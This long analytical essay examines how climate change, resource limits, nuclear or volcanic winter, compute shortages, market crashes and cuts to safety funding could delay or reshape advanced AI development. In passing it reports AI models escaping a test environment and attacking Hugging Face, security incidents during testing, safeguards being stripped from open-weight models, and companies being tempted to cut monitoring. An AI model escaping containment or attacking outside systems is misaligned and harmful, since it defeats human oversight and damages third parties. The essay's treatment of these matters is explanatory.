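Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018), in *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, studied the four countries that export most of the world's maize. The chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year is close to zero today, but rises to 7% a year with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. At 7% a year, such a failure has about an even chance within a decade. The study assumed farmers would keep growing the same varieties in the same places, so the 4°C figure is too pessimistic if they adapt.

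*Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure* (Gaupp et al., 2019) found that the risk of several breadbaskets failing at once had risen since the 1960s for wheat, maize and soybeans but had fallen for rice. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) estimated that each degree of warming reduces world food production by about 120 calories per person per day, and that adaptation and rising incomes would offset about a third of the losses by 2100. Losses on that scale would be a disaster for many poor people, but rich countries could still feed their engineers.

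Economists disagree about how much poorer warming will make the world. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) estimated that incomes would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further warming. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. The team's corrected estimate was 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty. Even the original figure implies a loss of less than one percentage point of growth a year. Spending on AI has been growing so fast that a loss of this size would be hard to notice for a long time.

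Conflict and migration could do more damage to particular states. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 11 experts with differing views on how much climate affects war within countries. On average, they gave a 13% chance that climate would substantially raise the risk with 2°C of warming and a 26% chance with 4°C, but they thought poverty and weak government had mattered more so far. *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that researchers mostly study places that are already violent, which makes the link look stronger and more general than it is. The World Bank projected in 2021 that up to 216 million people could have to move within their own countries by 2050, but mostly in regions that build little of the AI supply chain.

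Expensive energy hurts households and heavy industry more than AI companies. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that energy accounted for only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the models they studied, far less than chips or staff. Doubling electricity prices would therefore raise the cost of a similar model by about 2% to 6%. A government that had to subsidise food and fuel might have less money for AI, but private companies pay for most AI development.

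### Will resources run out first?

A more radical view is that resource limits will end the AI boom before AI becomes dangerous. It derives from *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972), which used a computer model, World3, to project population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In the model's standard run, as mines and wells are depleted, industry must use a growing share of its output to extract materials. Too little is left to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output peaks and then collapses during the 21st century.

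In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared four runs of World3 with data from the decades after the model was built. In the two runs that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade of the study, followed by collapse in one and a gentler decline in the other. If the model is right, AI companies will soon have to compete for power and materials in a shrinking economy.

Data centres and power grids need large amounts of copper. PwC estimated that by 2035 about 32% of chip production will rely on copper supplies that drought could disrupt, rising to 58% by 2050 if the world doesn't cut emissions, according to Techzine's *Climate change threatens one-third of global chip production*.

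The best reply is that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people look for more, recycle it and find substitutes. The economist William Nordhaus criticised this kind of model in the 1970s for leaving out that response. Known copper reserves would last about 40 years at the present rate of mining, but the figure was roughly the same several decades ago, and miners have kept finding more since. The mining company BHP estimated that data centres account for about 1% of copper demand, and AI companies could pay far more for copper than builders or carmakers, so they would be among the last to stop buying it.

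This reply works better for copper than for a stable climate, which nobody can buy on a market. It also doesn't show that AI can keep growing at its present pace. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. If their electricity use doubled every year, they would need the world's entire 2024 supply after about six years. Physical limits will therefore slow the growth of compute unless chips become much more efficient. But that slowdown could easily come after very capable AI exists. The stronger claim, that industry as a whole will collapse first, relies on a highly simplified model that can fit the past and still be wrong about the turning point.

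### Climate dates and AI dates

Climate change can delay AI only if serious damage comes before very capable AI does. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Progress since then has led some forecasters to expect this much sooner, and Mowshowitz thinks AI might begin to improve itself with little human help in 2027.

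Some of the worst climate damage could come from tipping points, thresholds past which a change sustains itself. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) estimates both the thresholds and how long each change would take. The most disputed tipping point is the collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimates that it will happen around mid-century, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021, with medium confidence, that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100.

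| Change | Estimated timing |
|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 (Grace and colleagues) |
| High water stress at 40% or more of existing chip factories | By 2030 |
| 2°C of warming, with middling emissions | Around 2050 |
| Collapse of the Atlantic current | 2025–2095 (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen); probably after 2100, if at all (the climate panel) |
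| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | About a century, once warming passes roughly 3.5°C |
| Loss of the Greenland ice sheet | Thousands of years, once warming passes roughly 1.5°C |

If very capable AI arrives by the early 2030s, climate change will have almost no effect on when it does. Water stress at chip factories is the only kind of damage in the table that comes that early, and chipmakers have shown they can cope with it.

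If the AI forecasts are 30 years too early, developers in the 2060s would be working in a world more than 2°C warmer, with frequent food crises and perhaps a weakening Atlantic current. States might have less to spend on research and more reason to distrust each other. But the chip industry would have had time to replace its factories and move some of them to safer places. Gradual environmental damage would therefore probably slow AI development less than the harm to humanity would suggest, unless it brought down governments in the countries that make chips.

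### Nuclear and volcanic winter

A nuclear war could cause as much disruption in months as climate change would over generations. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, and block sunlight for years.

Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, modelled six nuclear wars. World food production falls by about 7% within five years in the smallest, between India and Pakistan, and by about 90% within three or four years in the largest, between the United States and Russia. Assuming that countries would stop trading food, they estimated that the number of people with nothing to eat by the end of the second year would be about 255 million for the smallest war, up to 2.5 billion for larger wars between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion for the largest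 war.

Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 weapons between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and other researchers objected that the simulated area, based on a suburb of Atlanta, had much less to burn than a dense Asian city. People might also prevent many of the deaths. Denkenberger and Pearce (2014), in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, argued that survivors could grow food without much sunlight, for example by raising mushrooms on dead trees or bacteria on natural gas. That would take planning and cooperation, which would be scarce after a nuclear war.

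Volcanoes can also dim the sun, by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia killed tens of thousands of people nearby and led to failed harvests and food riots in Europe the next year. *Huge volcanic eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022) puts the chance of an eruption at least that large this century at one in six, or about 2% in any decade. The cooling after Tambora was milder and shorter than in Xia and colleagues' smallest war, so a repeat would probably reduce food production less. A super-eruption would be far worse, but Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimated that one happens only about every 17,000 years.

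A much smaller eruption could disrupt AI development more if it happened near major chipmakers. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, point to the Tatun volcanoes on the edge of Taipei, where ash could close the ports and airports that Taiwan's chipmakers rely on.

The size of the famine would largely determine how much of the chip industry survived. After an eruption like Tambora's or the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, rich countries could outbid poorer ones for food, and chip factories outside the war zone could keep running. Financial panic and broken supply routes might slow AI development for a year or two, while most of the deaths would be in countries that play no part in that development.

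After a war between the United States and Russia, the AI industry would probably not survive in its present form. Bombs would destroy much of the American power grid and many of its data centres. Taiwan and South Korea might escape the bombing, but they import most of their fuel and much of their food, so their factories would soon lose power and their staff would go hungry. The Netherlands, where ASML builds its chipmaking machines, could be a target because it belongs to NATO. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) found that Australia and New Zealand had some of the best prospects of feeding their people, but neither country makes advanced chips.

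Survivors could keep some existing computers running as long as they had electricity and spare parts. They could copy model weights and run small models, but they couldn't replace chips that failed. To make new ones, they would have to restore the factories and the supply of pure chemicals, precision optics and trained engineers, which no single country can provide on its own even today.

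## From less computing to years of delay

Most of these shocks would slow AI by limiting compute. But a company with half the chips it expected doesn't necessarily advance half as fast, because its researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. To estimate the delay, we need to know how much AI's abilities depend on compute, and how much the search for better methods depends on it too.

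### A formula for delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of this. They measured AI by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so methods that are twice as efficient are worth as much as twice the compute. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which also use compute:

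dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the efficiency of the methods, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- E is the compute used for experiments.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
- λ measures how much extra experiments help.

When E grows at a steady exponential rate, A settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. Compute therefore drives both parts of progress, and if training and experiments keep their shares of it,

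growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ measures how much extra training compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete when the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes those tasks about 2.8 times as long. Better methods account for the rest of the historical growth in task length. Whitfill and colleagues also reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of its models.

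Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes built with the same methods. A single value of γ fitted both families well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, though the gains seemed to level off a little at the top of that range. Two families is a small sample, and the researchers didn't consider the test decisive.

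Suppose the time horizon is 2.5 hours and doubles every seven months. After 42 months, six doublings bring it to 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If a shock halves the exponential growth rate of compute, the same six doublings take 84 months. Compute that had been growing fivefold a year would still grow about 2.2-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the remaining progress happens during the slow period. If the levelling-off in the test was real, delays would be longer still, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

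A disruption would work the same way. A cut in compute growth in 2027 would hardly affect what AI can do that year, but it could delay a milestone due in the 2030s by several years.

### The forecasts against the record

Progress has been much faster than this so far. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If it had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached week-long tasks around the start of 2028. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached that level by November 2026, and gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months.

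This counts against the steady historical trend that Whitfill and colleagues based their formula on. Even in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, compared with 197 days over the whole period since 2019. None of this tests the forecast of a slowdown, because the slowdown in OpenAI's projections hasn't started yet.

AI's contribution to its own development probably explains some of the acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute, not labour, limits the search for better methods. On that assumption, a million AI researchers would add nothing without more compute for experiments. The assumption also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without new chips. They said their model holds only until one begins.

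METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled casts doubt on the assumption. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. But the measured speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR couldn't tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

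Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the formula. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference was small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. AI labour can grow much faster. With their figures, if the labour available for research grew tenfold a year and compute fivefold, halving compute's growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only about 30%. That assumes the AI systems doing the research keep running after the shock, which also requires chips.

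Another explanation for the acceleration is that companies got a temporary boost by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful work. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, gave this explanation and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. By November, the time horizon's growth showed no sign of slowing.

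The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and everyday work inside the companies also suggests this. If the danger depends on AI doing messy work with little help, that danger may be further off than the benchmarks suggest, and a shock would have more time to take effect.

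The measurements also have problems, but most affect the estimated task lengths more than the speed of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth was therefore unusually easy, which is a reason not to expect the same return on compute in future.

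The same proportional shock now causes a shorter delay. At the current speed, six doublings take about 22 months, so halving the growth rate adds another 22 months instead of 42.

### Losing most of the chips at once

The formula covers slower growth in compute, but a war could also destroy chips that companies already have. If a company lost 90% of its compute and the remainder then grew fivefold a year, it would regain its earlier level in about 17 months. If its compute only doubled each year, recovery would take more than three years. The delay therefore depends at least as much on how quickly companies can rebuild as on how much they lose.

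If they can't rebuild, the slowdown continues. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model in which the time horizon trend slows when compute grows more slowly and speeds up when AI automates research. A 2026 simulation used a modified version to compare two companies during an AI takeoff, the period when AI automates its own development. One company's compute stays level, while the other's drops to a tenth and remains there. The second company takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to the next, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A step that would take the first company six months would take the second about three years.

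The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps its best model and can keep training it. Progress is ten times slower at first, but partly recovers because researchers keep finding better methods and each hour of training on the remaining chips achieves more. The real slowdown might be larger if new abilities required training a model from scratch. If the cut came two years before AI could do all of a company's coding, the slowdown would be about fivefold.

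The two approaches differ most when compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress gradually fades because ideas get harder to find and nothing compensates. In the takeoff simulation, AI systems doing research can sustain progress even with a fixed number of chips. A chip shortage could therefore stall AI if it came early, but might only slow it if AI had already taken over most research.

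### Longer lead times

AI development may slow down even without a shock. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but the largest projects need new power plants and chip factories. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Given these longer project times, Epoch AI expected one around 2035.

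The estimate is rough. Epoch AI also mentioned eight months per tenfold increase and thought four was plausible. Companies can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. They can also keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Spending by the big cloud companies was still rising steeply in late 2026, so longer lead times hadn't obviously slowed investment yet.

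If Epoch AI is right, forecasters who compare a disruption with the old trend will exaggerate the delay, because part of it would have happened anyway. But a disruption could also lengthen lead times. Suppose companies increase their compute tenfold every two years, and shortages of power equipment add a year to each step. The growth rate falls by a third, so by Whitfill and colleagues' formula the six doublings that took 42 months would take 63, even if no chips were lost. Slow permits or cautious lenders could have the same effect.

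### What a freeze stores up

A delay may not last once the disruption ends, because chips or methods that have built up unused allow a jump in progress when work resumes. The size of this overhang depends partly on whether methods improve without new compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3.5 each year. If that continued during a two-year halt to new training runs, developers would restart with methods about twelve times as efficient. With γ at 0.45, the tasks AI could complete would be only about three times as long, which is about a year's progress at the old seven-month doubling time, or six months' at the recent one.

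The annual figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. It also comes from years when companies were running a growing number of experiments, so we can't use it to estimate how fast methods would improve if that number stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, if experimental compute stayed level and β were 1, methods would improve about 3.5-fold over the two years instead of twelvefold. If experiments stopped altogether, methods wouldn't improve at all.

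The historical record doesn't easily show which is right, because compute and methods improved together. AI companies evidently think experiments matter. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on them, according to an estimate cited by Whitfill and colleagues. Epoch AI expects that with less compute, researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments and find new methods more slowly.

The recent acceleration is the main evidence on the other side. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Better methods account for only part of progress, so a doubling would mean they are arriving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding them, researchers would be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra's best guess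 is about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

This suggests that methods can improve quickly without a matching increase in experiments. But a shock that takes away chips reduces both experiments and AI labour. On Cotra's simple assumption, halving the experiments alone would slow the discovery of methods by about 30%, and halving both would slow it by half.

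The number of improvements left unused also depends on what the shock stops. During a chip shortage, companies would keep training with the chips they had and build each improvement into their models as they found it, so few would be left unused. A legal ban on large training runs that allowed other research would leave many more unused. If governments stopped new data centres while chip factories kept working, chips would also pile up in warehouses until the ban ended.

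Suppose both kinds of overhang built up during a two-year ban, with 25 times as much training compute available and methods twelve times as efficient. By Whitfill and colleagues' figures, once developers could use all of it, AI could complete tasks about 13 times as long as before. That is slightly more than two years of the old trend would have produced, so the ban would have replaced two years of gradual progress with one jump.

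Something like a chip overhang has happened before. By 2012, gamers had paid for years of chip development that AI researchers had barely used. That year, researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games. It misidentified 15% of the images in a standard contest, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

The size of the jump may matter more for safety than the date. When progress is gradual, researchers can study a model that does a week's work before anyone builds one that does a month's. A thirteenfold jump could take developers from month-long tasks to year-long ones with nothing in between, so they might not find out that a safeguard had stopped working until they had built a much more dangerous system. Several companies could also restart at once, each worried about being last, and nothing would make them resume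 in small steps unless a government stepped in.

Physical destruction would leave the smallest overhang, because companies would wait years for new chip factories and regain compute gradually. After a financial crash, most chips would already be running, but funding might return faster than safety staff. A lifted ban or a sudden government order to restart could produce the sharpest jump.

### When only the leader is hit

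In the scenarios so far, every developer slows down equally. But a strike on one country's data centres, a local ban or the bankruptcy of one laboratory could slow some developers and not others. Suppose the leading developer is one year ahead of its nearest follower, both normally advance at the same speed, and a shock halves the speed of one or both for four years. The table shows each developer's progress in years of normal development, counted from the follower's starting point.

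| | Leader after four years | Follower after four years | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 5 | 4 | None |
| Both slow down | 3 | 2 | Two years |
| Only the leader slows down | 3 | 4 | One year |
| Only the follower slows down | 5 | 2 | None |

When only the leader slows down, the delay at the frontier can't exceed its original lead, because the follower then takes over. If the follower were a year behind, destroying all the leader's laboratories would delay the world's most capable AI by only a year. If it were three months behind, the delay would be three months. The follower might slow down too if it relied on copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's models.

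If AI speeds up research, these gaps could become less stable. A developer that is slightly ahead has better AI systems to do its research, which may help it pull further ahead. If it lost enough chips in a shock, a rival could gain that advantage instead.

An unequal shock could also erase the lead that gives a company time to be careful. A company with a one-year lead can spend six months testing a system and still be first. If a shock leaves two rivals level, neither can do that without expecting to fall behind, so the result is at most a short delay and a closer race. The exception is a shock that sets back a reckless leader and lets a more careful developer take its place.

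A shock that slows the leader and the follower equally delays the frontier by more and can also give the leader more time to be careful. In the second row of the table, the leader is still one year of normal progress ahead, but the follower needs two years to cover that distance because both are moving at half speed. A worldwide chip shortage comes closest to this case, although the loss of Taiwan's factories would hit American companies harder than Chinese ones.

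## What happens to safety work and existing models in a crisis

Using a delay to make AI safer would depend partly on funding for safety work, much of which comes from the industry that a crash would hit. Meanwhile, existing models would keep running, perhaps under owners who badly needed cash.

### Who pays for safety work

AI companies do a lot of safety work themselves, but outsiders can see only part of the resources it takes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models do. Staff numbers look small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

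Independent researchers rely mostly on donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose combined expected giving for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics.

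Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit from it. The next largest funder on the list, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large part of OpenAI.

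Governments spend much less. DSIT, Britain's technology department, planned to give the country's AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs on $15 million a year, though the think tank Institute for Progress estimates it needs at least $84 million. A recession would squeeze these budgets too, though they don't follow AI share prices from day to day.

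A much larger sum may be coming. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes an estimate that Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Two trading days later, the price was $87.64 and the total was about $144 billion. The $12 billion difference was more than six times what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in all of 2026.

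These gifts are for charity in general, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

A crash would take a while to affect safety groups that already have long grants. Coefficient, for example, has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that might be misaligned. New groups would immediately have trouble finding money.

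### Less money and less credibility

Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could seriously harm safety work. He inferred from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of more than halving within a year. They didn't fall that far, but the warning applies to any later crash. Many donors hold AI shares, which tend to fall when other investments do, so donors could lose half their capital at once. People who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and laws might be harder to pass for some years. Cancelled projects and hostile press coverage would lower morale, and people in the field would start to quarrel, which would attract more hostile coverage.

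Todd expected the loss of funding to be milder than the one in 2023, which followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Earlier that year, FTX's charitable fund had said it would give away at least $100 million within twelve months, and AI safety was one of its main causes. People left their jobs to start new projects, but the fund was gone within months. More applicants then competed for about as much money as before.

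Todd thought that if a crash meant slower AI development, the field would at least need the money less urgently. This is the idea behind "mission hedging", in which donors hold investments that pay off most when their cause most needs money. One of his readers drew the opposite conclusion, that a donor who hopes to make good use of a delay should own assets that rise when AI shares fall. Todd thought giving up AI shares would be very expensive, because they might beat the market tenfold if AI transformed the economy.

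A safety group can hold enough cash to cover a year or two of spending without settling that argument. Such a reserve costs little and would save the group from laying off its researchers just when a delay had given them more time.

### A chance to pass laws

Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, is more hopeful about the politics, arguing that a crash would leave the laboratories distracted and short of money, turn journalists against them, and make the public furious about the waste. Remmelt wants campaigners to prepare for that moment instead of waiting for AI to cause an accident, because models will already be very dangerous by the time an accident is bad enough to convince people, and the industry may still have enough backing to carry on. Others in the same debate have suggested using a lull in lobbying to require approval before release, with independent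 auditors checking each company's safety tests.

Remmelt agrees with Todd that a crash would make people ridicule talk of powerful AI, and so looks to a broad coalition of groups that often oppose each other, but doubts that AI safety researchers know how to build one. A reader, Karthik Tadepalli, replied that there might be no crash to exploit because the American government might prop up the companies.

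Congress has passed lasting laws after crashes, but they dealt with the practices that had cost people money. It regulated share sales in 1933, after the crash of 1929. In July 2002, four days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, it passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. After an AI crash, Congress would be more likely to regulate data centre debt or misleading forecasts than to require tests of models for deception.

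Britain's extra £120 million came after incidents that made AI look dangerous. A crash would give little reason to spend more on safety, because it would make AI look overrated.

Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, written in the months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, explains how AI shares could crash while AI kept improving. Investors can bet on AI only by buying chips, data centres and companies, and many of these bets depend on futures that can't all happen. For example, investors had paid both for a future in which a few countries run AI for everyone else and for one in which each country needs its own data centres. Some investors will therefore lose money however well AI does, and their losses could frighten the rest.

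Leicht expects the leading developers to survive a crash, but AI policy to suffer. Experts on frontier AI earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others did, so a crash would look like proof that they were wrong. Populists who wanted a crackdown for other reasons would have an excuse to ignore them.

He advises these experts to keep quiet for a while and come back when the conversation resumes. That might protect their reputations, but it would waste much of the extra time for making policy that a crash had provided. One possible benefit he sees is that policymakers might stop judging AI by its latest products, which reveal little about the models that companies use only internally.

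We can already check some of these predictions. Todd was right that donors' money would move with AI shares. Leicht thought a crash would strengthen anti-AI populism, but American voters turned against data centres while AI companies were still raising record sums. Remmelt's case rested partly on OpenAI and Anthropic each losing over $5 billion a year. OpenAI still loses a lot of money, but Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Remmelt also thought the bubble would most likely burst by 2027, which could still happen.

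Nobody can test the predictions about the aftermath of a crash until one happens. But the people who warn about AI have better evidence now than when Todd and Remmelt wrote. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could still point to that incident after a fall in share prices, so the warnings might be harder to dismiss as hype.

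### What companies cut first

Safety work at OpenAI has sometimes lacked resources even when money was plentiful. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the promise.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research work as its head of safety left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had also shut down the team that assessed catastrophic risks, to streamline the company before going public. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Nobody disputes that senior staff in other teams now handle biological and cyber risks,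 and nobody seems to have lost a job.

The layoffs at technology companies in 2022 and 2023 are a better guide to what happens when companies want to save money. Twitter laid off most of its ethical AI team in November 2022. In March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft closed a team that helped its designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept a separate office that wrote the rules, and the team it closed didn't work on catastrophic risks, but the company was cutting spending on AI oversight only weeks after announcing a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

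Older industries show a similar tendency. Rose (1990) found that American airlines, especially smaller ones, had more accidents after less profitable periods. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that more workers got hurt when American companies were short of cash. In 1999, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and federal investigators later blamed cost-cutting, among other things, for the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery.

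Nuclear power is an exception. Hausman (2014) studied American reactors that utilities had sold to companies competing in the electricity market. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had a strong financial reason to prevent faults.

AI companies have a financial reason to prevent faults that quickly lose them customers, such as a model that deletes people's files. They have much less financial reason to look for a hidden tendency to deceive that might matter only in a later model. In a downturn they would probably protect the first kind of work and cut the second. They would also be tempted to cut monitoring. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute of the models it covers, switching it off would free a sixth of the compute that the models and monitoring use together.

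### The models that already exist

Existing models would still be usable if training halted. A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly.

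Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer can't recall them. Users can strip out the safeguards with a little extra training. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. If all training stopped tomorrow, criminals could still use open-weight models to hack. If only the companies with closed models stopped, open-weight developers might catch up in about half a year.

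Plenty of computers would remain to run these models on, even if the leading laboratories went bankrupt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A long halt in AI development could help defend against hacking, because a model that has stopped improving will gradually run out of new software flaws to find. Engineers can use the same model to find and fix those flaws first, if they still have jobs. A halt would help less against engineered diseases, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

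The owners of closed models could do more harm than usual if they were desperate for money. According to Mowshowitz, in October Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, so it will have to pay for most of that from future income. If a company in this position lost income, it could sell access to customers it now refuses, or drop limits that annoy paying users.

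A company close to failure could also turn to the armed forces. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, and that all four reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They did so during a boom, and a failing company would find it harder to refuse a defence ministry that wanted a model without the usual limits, or wanted to take over the company. The ministry might guard the weights better than the company had, but outsiders would learn less about how the model behaved.

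If a company did fail, a court would have to sell its assets to pay its creditors. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the sale included DNA data from millions of customers. A nonprofit led by the company's founder bought the assets for $305 million, outbidding a drug company. The weights of a frontier model could be auctioned in the same way, although the American government can block foreign buyers on security grounds.

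### Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991

The Soviet nuclear arsenal is the best-documented case of a dangerous technology remaining when the money to look after it ran out. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it had close to 30,000 nuclear weapons, spread across several of the new countries. It also had about 600 tonnes of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium that were not in weapons.

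The Soviet system had protected this material more with closed cities, guards and fear of the secret police than with locks and careful records. Some plants kept unrecorded surpluses to cover production shortfalls, so nobody knew exactly how much there was. Then inflation destroyed the value of wages, which the state often paid months late.

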